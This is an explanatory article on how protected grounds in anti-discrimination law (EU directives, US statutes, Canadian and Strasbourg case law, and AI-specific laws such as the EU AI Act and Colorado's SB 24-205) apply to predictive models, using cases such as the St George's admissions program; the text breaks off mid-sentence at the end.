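# Protected grounds in anti-discrimination law as constraints on machine learning

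## What anti-discrimination law forbids and when a predictive model falls under it

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, schools, businesses and public bodies from treating people worse because of certain characteristics, such as race, sex, age, disability and religion. Each is called a protected ground or, in some statutes, a "protected characteristic" or "protected class". Most of these laws were written before machine learning became widespread and contain no rules about software. They still apply when an organisation makes decisions with the help of a predictive model, a program that estimates something unknown about a person from data. Employers use such models to sort job applications, banks to decide on loans and insurers to set prices.

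An early case is the admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it in the 1970s to do the first sift of applications. He wanted to reduce the work, and the school hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors. According to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Franglen analysed how staff chose candidates and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

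The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, discovered this in 1986, shortly after publishing an article that accused other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. Collier (2020) recalled in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that Franglen responded, "It used to be worse". The next day the two lecturers wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which at the time enforced Britain's law on race discrimination.

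In February 1988 the Commission concluded that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds, in breach of the Race Relations Act 1976, and had also discriminated against women. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants, so some 1,500 a year were turned down without an interview, and none of them could have told from the rejection alone whether sex or racial origin was the reason. The Commission had the power under the Act to serve a non-discrimination notice but decided against it. The school offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

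St George's was not excused by having a better record on race than most of its neighbours, though about 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Nor was it excused because the program, as Lowry and Macpherson pointed out, had introduced no new bias and reproduced what the selectors were already doing. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, but the Commission considered that everyone who takes part in computer-assisted selection has a responsibility to find out.

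### The parts of a predictive model

Franglen worked out his rules by hand. Machine learning automates that step, and it comes with a small vocabulary.

A feature is a piece of information about a person that the model takes in, such as an exam grade or a postcode. The target is what the model predicts, such as whether a borrower will repay. The training data are past cases for which the organisation knows both the features and the target. A learning algorithm searches for the formula that best reproduces the target in those cases. The formula gives a new person with features *x* a score *s(x)*. The organisation sets a threshold *t* and says yes when *s(x)* ≥ *t*.

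A lender that works this way can err by approving people who default or by refusing people who would have repaid. If repayment is the "positive" outcome, the false-positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model approves, and the false-negative rate is the share of good borrowers whom it refuses. A model that refuses 20 of every 100 good borrowers has a false-negative rate of 20%. Raising the approval threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate, though either may stay the same. The lender has trouble measuring both rates because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

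At St George's, the target was the panel's own grading, so the 90–95% correlation measured how closely the program copied the selectors. It was not evidence about who would make a good doctor.

### Context, ground and conduct

A decision is unlawful discrimination only if it meets all three of these conditions. It must fall in a protected context, which is an area of life, such as employment or housing, where the prohibition applies. It must involve a protected ground. And it must amount to prohibited conduct, which for predictive models usually means direct or indirect discrimination. The St George's program met all three: the context was education, the grounds were race and sex, and the conduct was marking people down.

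Many unfair decisions fail at least one of these conditions. Suppose a bank's model rejects a man's loan application because he applied from an Android phone. The reason might be that Android users in the training data repaid slightly less often than iPhone users. Even if he has never missed a payment and reasonably finds the refusal absurd, he has no ordinary discrimination claim, because the type of phone a person uses is not a protected ground.

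His case is stronger if Android users in that market come disproportionately from one ethnic group. The phone is then a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected ground, and the refusals may be indirect discrimination against that group. The protected ground in his claim would still be ethnicity, and the phone would only be evidence.

Courts have limited room to help people like him by recognising new grounds. Some human rights treaties have open-ended lists of protected grounds, but the EU's equality directives do not. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, confirmed in *Zetschek* that the grounds in the main employment directive are exhaustive.

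### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. A company discriminates directly if it announces that it will not recruit people of a certain ethnicity, or if its model deducts points for that ethnicity. The nearest doctrine in the United States, "disparate treatment", is narrower.

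EU law allows few excuses for direct discrimination. Age is the main exception, because employers and governments can defend an age limit as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate employment aim. The Court of Justice still examines closely what age is supposed to predict. When Italy barred people over 30 from being recruited as police commissioners, the Court held that the limit would breach EU law if the job did not require particular physical capacities, and that if it did, a fitness test might serve the same purpose with less harm. A model that uses age to estimate something an employer could measure directly is open to the same objection.

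A victim of discrimination need not belong to the protected group. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, the Court of Justice accepted that a person can suffer discrimination by association with an ethnic group, even without a close relationship to its members. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the separate European Convention on Human Rights, has also extended protection to people whom the discriminator wrongly takes for members of a group. The Court of Justice has yet to rule explicitly on such mistakes, but the European Commission counts 19 Member States that prohibit this "discrimination by assumption". This matters for models that infer ethnicity, since a program like the one at St George's could easily have marked down an applicant born in Lahore to English parents.

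The EU directives also treat an instruction to discriminate as discrimination. A client who tells a software supplier to screen out older applicants might therefore be liable for the instruction, whatever the supplier then does. This is largely untested, as experts cited by the European Commission found only 23 cases on instructions of any kind between 2002 and 2025. In seven Member States, the rule applies only when the instruction comes from someone above the recipient in a hierarchy, and a client and a supplier may have no such relationship.

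Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and whoever applies it cannot justify it by a legitimate aim and by means that are appropriate and necessary. The corresponding American term is "disparate impact", though the tests differ. Intention is irrelevant. *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) explains that an organisation remains responsible even if it can prove that it did not know its AI system was discriminating.

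A Dutch case from 2014 illustrates the test. It involved no AI, but the reasoning was of the same kind. Dazure, an insurer, asked the Dutch equality body whether it could set life insurance premiums by postcode. People on low incomes die earlier on average, so an insurer can expect to pay out sooner on their policies. Dazure used the average income in a customer's postcode area in place of the customer's own income, and charged more where incomes were lower. In the Netherlands low income correlates with an immigrant background, so non-white customers were more likely to face the higher premiums.

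The equality body saw no direct discrimination, because Dazure asked for a postcode and not for anyone's ethnicity. It did find that the neutral-looking rule put non-white people at a disadvantage, so the rule needed a justification. The equality body accepted Dazure's aim, which was to offer the lowest possible premium in each postcode category with little paperwork, as legitimate. Two academic experts confirmed that income predicts life expectancy well, so the method was appropriate. No equally practical alternative would have avoided the disadvantage, and the equality body considered the disadvantage proportionate to the aim. It concluded that Dazure could go ahead. Poorer people did pay more, but Dutch equal treatment law does not prohibit discrimination by income.

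An equality body gave this advice at the insurer's request, and a court hearing a customer's complaint might have weighed things differently. Still, the advice shows how much predictive accuracy can count in a defendant's favour. If postcodes had predicted life expectancy poorly, Dazure's case would have failed before anyone considered alternatives.

In court, a claimant first presents facts from which a judge can presume discrimination, which may include statistics. The burden of proof then shifts to the defendant, who has to show that there was no discrimination or, in a claim of indirect discrimination, that the practice was justified.

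Claims about models often fail early because the people affected cannot see the data. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* that non-discrimination law generally gives them no right to the other side's information. Data protection law has proved more useful. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe how drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company, used it to obtain an Amsterdam District Court order requiring the company to disclose the main criteria behind its automated decisions and the role of each. But better evidence will help only if judges know how to use it. In the European Commission's 2025 survey, 14 Member States and three quarters of the equality bodies that responded reported significant obstacles in applying the shift of the burden of proof, mostly because courts and lawyers did not know or understand the rule.

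### Which grounds count in which contexts

The protected grounds depend on the jurisdiction and the activity being regulated. American federal law has separate statutes for employment, credit and housing, each with its own list. The EU has four main equality directives, which every Member State must write into its national law. Together they cover six grounds, but they cover all six only in employment.

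| Ground | Work and vocational training | Social protection | Education | Goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, including healthcare | Yes | Yes, including housing |
| Sex | Yes | Social security | No | Yes |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | No |

The same feature can thus be lawful in one model and unlawful in another. EU law requires an employer to justify using a hiring model that marks down applicants over 60. The directives don't cover a letting agency whose tenant-screening model does the same, but they would if the model marked down an ethnic group instead.

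The Court of Justice takes a broad view of the contexts that anti-discrimination law covers. In December 2025 it held that renting out public family housing in Denmark is a "service", even though the landlords are non-profits and charge below-market rent. It had earlier held that the employment directive protects a self-employed video editor whose client refused to renew his contract because of his sexual orientation. By that reasoning, a model that allocates work to freelancers could well fall under the employment rules, however their contracts describe the relationship.

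Many Member States also go beyond the directives. French law prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability, which might have made Dazure's pricing a harder case there. Austrian law protects parenthood and social standing. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues therefore advise technology companies to check the national law of every country in which they operate.

In July 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive to fill the gap in the bottom row of the table. It would extend protection for religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation to social protection, education, and goods and services, including housing. Adoption requires a unanimous vote of the Member States in the Council of the EU. In February 2025 the Commission saw no prospect of one and announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, but it changed its mind in July after what Devuyst (2025) calls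 "a storm of protest". A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the directive "would fill a major gap in the EU legislation on non-discrimination", and the Commission later told ministers that it had made the proposal one of its priorities for 2026.

Opposition in the Council has changed little. As of June 2025, three member states still opposed the directive, as Agence Europe reported in *Italy, Germany and Czech Republic still reject adoption of ‘anti-discrimination’ directive*. That November, a progress report by the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025), recorded that three unnamed delegations still had general reservations. One delegation wanted to remove social protection and education from the text. The cost of adapting services for disabled people was another obstacle, although several governments had calculated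 the costs and found them low or insignificant compared with the benefits.

Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, hoped for a deal if the Member States allowed it, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council wants to focus on fight against poverty*. The last formal meeting of employment and social ministers on its calendar was on 29 June. Two weeks later, the European Commission still described protection on the four grounds as limited to employment and vocational training in its report on the existing directives.

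## How a characteristic becomes a protected ground, and who decides

The directive stalled in the Council would extend protection on four grounds to new contexts, but it would not add a ground. The EU has little power to add one. The proposal rests on Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council act only on the six grounds that existing directives already cover. The Member States would have to amend the treaty before the EU could use the article against discrimination by income or body weight. Canadian judges, by contrast, have added several grounds to their constitution's list while deciding cases.

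### Open, closed and hybrid lists

A court's freedom to add grounds depends mostly on the wording of the prohibition. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) sorts European provisions into fully open, fully closed and hybrid systems. It considers the list of grounds separately from the list of exceptions, which are situations where unequal treatment on those grounds is still lawful. A provision can have a closed list of grounds and an open list of exceptions, or the reverse.

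Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is fully open because it reads "Everyone is equal before the law" and lists no grounds or exceptions. In principle, a court could use it to examine a rule that treats people differently according to the car they own, and would have to decide for itself what counts as a good reason for doing so.

The Racial Equality Directive is fully closed on direct discrimination, meaning that it covers only racial or ethnic origin and allows few exceptions. An employer may require a particular origin if that is a genuine and determining requirement of the job, and Member States may take measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin.

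Some lists of protected grounds are semi-closed, meaning that courts can add to them, but a new ground has to resemble those already listed. Article 21 of the Charter forbids discrimination "based on any ground such as" sex, race, colour and eleven others. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses similar words and ends its list with "or other status". Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that without the listed grounds as a benchmark, a complaint could rest on a person's taste for certain foods.

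| Provision | Grounds | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 20 | Open | Open |
| EU Charter, Article 21; European Convention, Article 14 | Semi-closed | Open |
| Most EU directives, direct discrimination | Closed | Closed |
| Most EU directives, indirect discrimination | Closed | Open |
| Employment directive, age | Closed | Semi-closed |

The exceptions can decide a case even when nobody disputes the ground. Dutch blood banks used to turn away sexually active gay men because of the higher risk of HIV. Dutch law had no public-health exception for direct discrimination by sexual orientation, so on a plain reading the policy was unlawful, however good the reason. The Dutch equality body avoided this result by holding that the policy distinguished by sexual behaviour and was therefore only indirect discrimination, which the blood banks could justify. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius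 call this an avoidance strategy. The outcome was sensible, but the strategy somewhat reduced legal certainty, which is the main advantage of a closed system.

An open list does not protect all grounds equally. The European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty" reasons for differences in treatment based on ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation, but accepts weaker reasons on some other grounds. A claimant therefore has to do more than get a characteristic recognised.

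### Grounds added by statute

In the United States, Congress has built up its list one statute at a time, and usually for one context at a time.

| Year | Federal statute | Main context | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Civil Rights Act, Title VII | Employment | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin |
| 1967 | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment | Age, from 40 |
| 1968 | Fair Housing Act | Housing | Race, colour, religion, national origin; sex from 1974; disability and familial status from 1988 |
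| 1973 | Rehabilitation Act | Federally funded programmes | Disability |
| 1974 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Sex, marital status; from 1976 also race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, past use of consumer credit rights |
| 1978 | Pregnancy Discrimination Act | Employment | Pregnancy, as part of sex |
| 1990 | Americans with Disabilities Act | Employment, public services, businesses open to the public | Disability |
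| 2008 | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | Employment, health insurance | Genetic information |

Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the bill that became the 1964 Act, proposed adding sex to its protected grounds on the House floor two days before the House voted. Historians still disagree about whether he was trying to defeat the bill. Other members wanted to add age, but Congress asked the Secretary of Labor for a study instead. The study, delivered in 1965, found little dislike of older workers, but it found that many employers refused to hire above a certain age and had hardly any evidence to support the limit. Congress legislated against such limits in 1967.

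The credit statute began as a response to lenders' treatment of women. Some lenders wanted a husband's signature, and some discounted a wife's income because she might become pregnant. When Congress widened the list in 1976, it included income from public assistance, which has no counterpart in the federal employment statutes. A lender's model therefore may not mark down an applicant merely because her income comes from welfare benefits, while an employer's model that did so would not, on that fact alone, violate any federal ban.

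The genetic information statute was largely preventive. Few Americans could show that they had lost a job or insurance over a genetic test, but many were avoiding tests because they feared they would. Congress left out life insurance, so life insurers can still ask about test results unless state law forbids it.

States and cities can go further than Congress. Michigan has banned discrimination by height and weight since the 1970s, and New York City followed in 2023. That same year, Seattle became the first American city to ban discrimination by caste. California's legislature passed a caste bill too, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it, saying that existing law already covered caste under other headings, such as ancestry. The British government had made a similar choice in 2018, when it decided not to add caste to the nine protected characteristics in the Equality Act 2010 and to let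 tribunals treat it as an aspect of ethnic origin.

As those two decisions suggest, reading an existing ground broadly can have the same effect as adding a new one. The best-known American example is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. Bills to add sexual orientation to federal employment law had been failing in Congress for decades.

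There are good arguments for leaving additions to the list of protected grounds to legislatures. An employer can look up a statutory list before it designs a hiring process, whereas case law develops slowly and depends on who happens to sue. An elected body also has more authority than a court to declare a distinction unacceptable, and the declaration itself has symbolic weight. But a group may have to wait a long time for a majority to support protecting it.

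### Grounds added by analogy

Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms prohibits discrimination in general and, "in particular", discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, age, disability, or national or ethnic origin. Because of the words "in particular", judges treat the listed grounds as examples and ask whether an unlisted ground is analogous to them. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Analogous Grounds* (2019) lists four that the Supreme Court of Canada has added: citizenship, sexual orientation, marital status, and membership of a First Nations band while living outside its reserve.

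The last of these comes from *Corbiere* (1999), which also supplies the test. The Indian Act required members of some bands to live on the reserve to vote in band elections. John Corbiere and other members of the Batchewana band who lived elsewhere challenged the rule. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Corbiere v Canada (1999)* (2009), Corbiere argued that "aboriginality-residence" was a ground analogous to those in section 15. The Supreme Court agreed and struck down the requirement.

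Earlier judgments used a loose set of indicators. In *Thibaudeau* (1995), as quoted by Alexi, a legal-research company, Justice Beverley McLachlin mentioned historical disadvantage, membership of a "discrete and insular minority", immutability, similarity to a listed ground and recognition by other courts or legislatures. *Corbiere* gave priority to immutability. In the passage that Alexi quotes, the judges looked for a characteristic that is "immutable or changeable only at unacceptable cost to personal identity", and they included characteristics that the government has no legitimate interest in expecting people to change. Band members can move house, but many could not return to the reserve, or could do so only by giving up work and schooling elsewhere. The Court avoided making place of residence in general a protected ground. It also held that a ground, once recognised, stays recognised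 in later cases.

A court can recognize a new protected ground and still reject the claim. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Egan v. Canada* (1995), a gay couple challenged a law that gave a pension allowance only to spouses of the opposite sex. The judges accepted sexual orientation as an analogous ground because it is "either unchangeable or changeable only at unacceptable personal costs", but the couple lost by five votes to four. Three years later, in *Vriend*, the Court relied on that ground to hold that Alberta had breached the Charter by leaving sexual orientation out of its human rights statute. It read sexual orientation into the statute's closed list of grounds, which extended the protection to employees of private employers in Alberta.

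In a tax case excerpted by Alexi, the judge held that a person's income level cannot be an analogous ground because it is not immutable.

The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted "other status" more broadly. Since the 1970s, it has held that the phrase refers to a personal characteristic by which people or groups can be told apart. It reads the phrase in line with the listed examples, but has not limited it to traits people are born with. In *Clift v. United Kingdom* (2010), the status was the length of a prison sentence. Prisoners serving 15 years or more needed a minister's approval for early release, while those serving life needed only the Parole Board's. Britain's highest court had held that a sentence was not a personal characteristic, but the European Court disagreed and found a violation.

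The Strasbourg court considers choice at a later stage, when it decides how strong the government's justification must be. In *Bah v. United Kingdom* (2011), it accepted immigration status as a ground but required less weighty reasons than it would have for a difference based on nationality, because people usually decide for themselves whether to migrate. A claimant who might fail at the threshold in Canada because the characteristic is not immutable can therefore proceed in Strasbourg, but under a weaker standard of review. However, Article 14 covers only the enjoyment of other Convention rights, so its broad list of grounds applies to a restricted set of situations.

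South Africa's Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act of 2000 contains a test for unlisted grounds in the statute itself, and the Act binds private parties as well as the state. After a long list of named grounds, it prohibits discrimination on any other ground where that discrimination meets at least one of these conditions:

- it causes or perpetuates systemic disadvantage;
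- it undermines human dignity;
- it adversely affects the equal enjoyment of a person's rights and freedoms in a serious manner, comparable to discrimination on a listed ground.

These conditions concern the effects of the discrimination, and a claimant need not show that the characteristic is hard to change. In 2018, the Equality Court in the Western Cape considered how the police distributed officers among neighbourhoods. Poor, mostly black areas with high murder rates had fewer officers per resident than wealthy ones. The court found unfair discrimination on grounds of race and poverty, though poverty is not on the list. A Canadian court applying *Corbiere* would have had trouble finding discrimination on the ground of poverty.

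### Grounds that courts have refused

Sonia Chacón Navas had been off sick for about eight months when her employer, the catering company Eurest, dismissed her in 2004. A Spanish court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether the employment directive protected her. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), the Court held that disability and sickness are different things. It then defined a disability as a limitation that results from physical, mental or psychological impairments, hinders a person's participation in professional life and will probably last a long time. Sickness as such was not on the directive's list of protected grounds, and the Court refused to extend the list by analogy. It later confirmed this position in *Zetschek*.

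Eight years later, in *Kaltoft* (2014), the Court likewise held that EU law contains no general principle against discrimination on grounds of obesity. Karsten Kaltoft had worked as a childminder for the Danish municipality of Billund for 15 years when it dismissed him, officially because there were fewer children to look after. He weighed more than 160 kilograms, and his weight had come up at the meeting about his dismissal. Kaltoft could not rely on the Charter's semi-closed list, because the Charter binds Member States only when they implement EU law, and no EU law dealt with obesity.

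Both rulings left open the possibility of a claim based on disability. By the time of *Kaltoft*, the Court had revised its definition of disability to reflect a United Nations convention, and it said that obesity could qualify if it caused a long-term limitation that hindered a worker's full participation on an equal basis with others. Someone whose weight affects their mobility may therefore have a claim, but a worker who can do the job perfectly well and is dismissed because the employer dislikes fat people has none. This is odd, because dismissing a worker who can do the job is harder to defend.

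American courts also refuse new grounds, but in constitutional law a refusal only denies a group closer review by judges. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws" and lists no grounds, so a person can challenge any distinction a state draws, though judges review some more closely than others. Most laws need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. A law that classifies people by race or national origin has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest ("strict scrutiny"), and one that classifies by sex has to be substantially related to an important objective ("intermediate scrutiny"). A group whose treatment triggers closer review is called a suspect or quasi-suspect class. The doctrine applies to a state agency's benefits model but not to a private bank's credit model.

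Judges deciding whether a group belongs in this category consider whether it has "obvious, immutable, or distinguishing characteristics", whether it has historically suffered discrimination, and whether it is a minority or politically powerless. The Supreme Court has declined to include poor people (1973), older people (1976) and people with intellectual disabilities (1985). In the 1985 case, *Cleburne*, the Court reasoned in part that legislatures had been passing laws to help people with intellectual disabilities, which suggested that they were not powerless. By that reasoning, getting onto a statutory list counts against a group in a constitutional case. The group home in *Cleburne* still won, because the city had no rational basis for requiring it to get a special permit.

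The current dispute is about transgender people. In *United States v. Skrmetti*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria but allows the same drugs for other conditions. Six of the nine justices voted to uphold the law, and five of them, a majority of the Court, held that it classified patients by age and medical use, not by sex or transgender status. Only transgender people seek the forbidden treatments, but they are also among the patients who may still receive the drugs for other reasons. The majority took this as proof that the law did not classify by transgender status, so it did not need to decide whether transgender people are a suspect class.

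Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have held that transgender people are not a suspect class. In her view, transgender status is not fixed at birth, some people later return to identifying with their birth sex, and the group is too diverse to be "discrete". She observed that, as far as she could tell, the Court had never accepted a new suspect class under this test. She also proposed counting only discrimination by law, not discrimination by private parties, because courts cannot measure how much private prejudice is enough. Lower courts' attempts to assess political power support her point about measurement. They had asked whether large law firms and medical organisations supported transgender litigants, or counted openly transgender officeholders. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, considered the history of legal discrimination ample and cited the government's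 expulsion of transgender people from the military.

In *West Virginia v. B. P. J* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld laws in West Virginia and Idaho that restrict girls' and women's sports teams to "biological females", treating them as sex classifications that pass intermediate scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the majority again declined to choose a standard for laws that classify by transgender status. The majority suggested that a rule excluding all transgender students from a mixed team would be such a law. Justice Thomas repeated that transgender people are not a suspect class, and Justice Sotomayor repeated that they are a quasi-suspect one. Federal appeals courts remain divided, so the standard of review for such a law may depend on where it applies.

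### Why some characteristics and not others

Judges and scholars usually justify treating a characteristic as a protected ground by saying that people cannot change it, that the group it defines has a history of stigma, or that it has nothing to do with merit. These reasons all fit race well but are harder to apply to religion, age and pregnancy.

Immutability cannot explain why the law protects religion, since people can and do leave their faith, or pregnancy, which is temporary and often planned. It would also cover musical talent, which nobody chooses but music schools select for without controversy. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius account for religion with a distinction from human rights law. Holding a belief belongs to the protected core of a person's identity, and nobody may reasonably demand that they give it up. Expressing it, for instance by wearing a headscarf at work, is further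 from the core, and there courts weigh other interests. The Canadian formula about "unacceptable cost to personal identity" works in much the same way. This reasoning fits pregnancy less well, because postponing a child by a year need not threaten anyone's identity. The objection there is that the timing is none of the employer's business, which is a judgment about the limits of an employer's power and does not follow from a trait being hard to change.

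A history of stigma explains the protection of pregnancy better, because employers routinely dismissed pregnant women. It also explains why the law protects religious minorities, though not why members of a country's dominant church get the same protection. It fails most clearly to explain the protection of age. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1976 that older people had not faced a history of purposeful unequal treatment comparable to that of racial minorities, and that everyone reaches old age if they live long enough. The Labor Department's study had supported the same view. EU law also protects workers of any age, including those turned down for being too young.

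Irrelevance to merit is perhaps the most intuitive reason to protect a characteristic, but it doesn't explain every protected ground. It explains religion, which is irrelevant to most jobs, and an exception can cover priests. Age, however, predicts some things that employers care about, which is one reason age rules have so many exceptions. Pregnancy is a clearer counterexample. Elisabeth Dekker applied for a post at a Dutch youth training centre in 1981, and the selection committee considered her the best candidate. She was three months pregnant. The centre's insurer would not have reimbursed her sickness benefits during maternity leave, and the centre said it could not afford a replacement, so it hired someone else. The Court of Justice held in 1990 that this was direct sex discrimination and that the financial loss from hiring her would not have justified it.

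*Dekker* matters for predictive models because a learning algorithm finds whatever correlates with its target, and some grounds exist partly to stop decision-makers from using information that would save them money. An accurate model can therefore discriminate directly, which it could never do if the law protected only characteristics that predict nothing.

No single reason covers all of the familiar grounds. A legislature can choose grounds without one, since it needs only a majority. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the choice as more political than technical. They list groups whose claims are still debated, including people with little education, people on low incomes, obese people and asylum seekers. Courts that reason by analogy have a harder task, because they have to say what the listed grounds have in common.

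### The lists in national constitutions

Political choices differ from country to country, even within the EU. In *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy*, Custers (2023) compared the equality provisions of all 27 Member States' constitutions, using English translations. He sorted the grounds into 15 categories, one of which, for example, combined race, ethnicity and skin colour.

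A constitution lists seven grounds on average. Bulgaria and Slovakia have the most, with 12 each. Belgium and Denmark list only two, while Ireland, Latvia and Luxembourg guarantee equality without naming any. The wording is exhaustive in 13 constitutions, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Poland, and open-ended in the other 14. Religion, sex and race are the most common grounds. The least common are sexual orientation, age and health, though the first two are among the six grounds in the EU directives. About half of the constitutions mention wealth or social status.

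The EU Charter has a longer list than any of them, with 14 grounds in the main paragraph of Article 21 and nationality in a separate one. It is the only one to mention genetic features, but it leaves out health, education, and personal or social status, each of which appears in at least one national constitution.

The lists differ partly because many constitutions date from before anyone campaigned for gay rights or disability rights, and amending them is slow. Portugal added sexual orientation in 2004 and Sweden in 2011, and the Netherlands added both sexual orientation and disability in 2023. Custers reads the remaining disagreement as a sign that nobody has settled on the right set of grounds, and he suggests shifting some attention from lists to whether a decision is unfair.

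His count excludes ordinary statutes and case law, so it is a poor guide to how well each country protects people in practice. Denmark's constitution names two grounds, but Danish employers may not discriminate on any of the six in the EU directives. Ireland's constitution names none, but the country's Employment Equality Acts cover nine, including membership of the Traveller community.

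## Lists of protected grounds in laws written for AI systems

Legislators who write rules for AI systems have to decide which protected grounds the rules cover. The EU and the Council of Europe refer to existing discrimination law. China and Colorado wrote their own lists, but Colorado repealed its list two years later. New York City requires employers to measure how their hiring tools treat people of each sex and each race or ethnicity.

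### Grounds taken from existing law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, score people for credit, price life and health insurance or decide who gets public benefits. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. An exception lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions.

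Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't list protected grounds, so providers have to find them in other EU law. The equality directives cover fewer grounds outside employment, so the list is shorter for a model that prices health insurance than for a hiring model. Article 10 also refers to fundamental rights, which may add disability and age to the insurance list, since Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights names both. But the Charter mainly binds public authorities, and it is unclear how much it requires a private insurer's supplier to check.

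Grounds that exist only in national law do not count as "Union law". A provider could therefore comply with Article 10 without checking how its model treats poor people, even if a French customer's use of the model breaks France's ban on discrimination based on economic vulnerability.

Because the AI Act refers to protected grounds in other laws, it keeps up when those laws change. On 20 November 2026, new EU rules on consumer credit began to apply. Lenders may not discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter when they set the conditions for getting a loan, though they can still justify different conditions by objective criteria. Providers of credit-scoring models now have a much longer list to work from, without any amendment to the AI Act. The directive stalled in the Council would have a similar effect on insurance models.

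The AI Act has short lists of its own in its outright bans, which have applied since February 2025. One ban forbids systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer a person's race, beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Political opinions and union membership are not among the six grounds in the equality directives, but come from data protection law, which treats them as sensitive. The ban does not cover systems that guess a person's age or sex from a photograph.

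The duty to examine data was set to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards for providers were late. The Parliament and the Council settled on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. Until then, a provider that never looks for bias does not breach Article 10, though an employer that uses its model can still be liable under the equality directives.

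The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, leaves even more to other laws. Article 10 requires governments to adopt or maintain measures to ensure that activities involving AI systems respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination, "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". The list of protected grounds therefore varies from one signatory to the next. Canada has signed, and its list would include the analogous grounds that its Supreme Court has recognised. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by members of the Council of Europe. Governments can either apply its principles directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means.

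### Colorado's list and its repeal

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first broad American statute on discrimination by AI systems. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their actual or perceived membership of a listed group. It named twelve grounds: race, colour, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, age, disability, genetic information, veteran status, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. A final clause added any other classification that state or federal law protects, such as sexual orientation, which Colorado's general Anti-Discrimination Act covers.

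The word "unlawful" made the list's effect unclear. Suppose a lender's model gave lower scores to everyone who filled in the application in Spanish. The Anti-Discrimination Act does not list limited English proficiency as a separate ground. On one reading, the new list added that ground and made the lender's practice algorithmic discrimination. On the other, the practice counted only if an existing law already prohibited it, so naming the ground added nothing. The second reading fits the wording better, but it leaves no obvious reason for the list.

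The bigger change was the duty attached to the list, which required companies that developed or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A bank would have had to look for disparities in advance, whereas ordinary discrimination law is mostly enforced after someone complains. The definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded systems that a company used solely to test itself for bias or to widen its pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

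Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but published his reservations at the same time, and within a month he and other officials were promising revisions. A year later the General Assembly still had not amended the law. Legislators eventually postponed its effective date from February to June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Colorado's law on constitutional grounds, including freedom of speech. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The Justice Department argued that the law breached the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause in two ways, by forcing companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex, and by allowing them to discriminate under an exemption for increasing diversity. The first argument also bears on federal employment law, which restricts practices with an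 unintended disparate impact.

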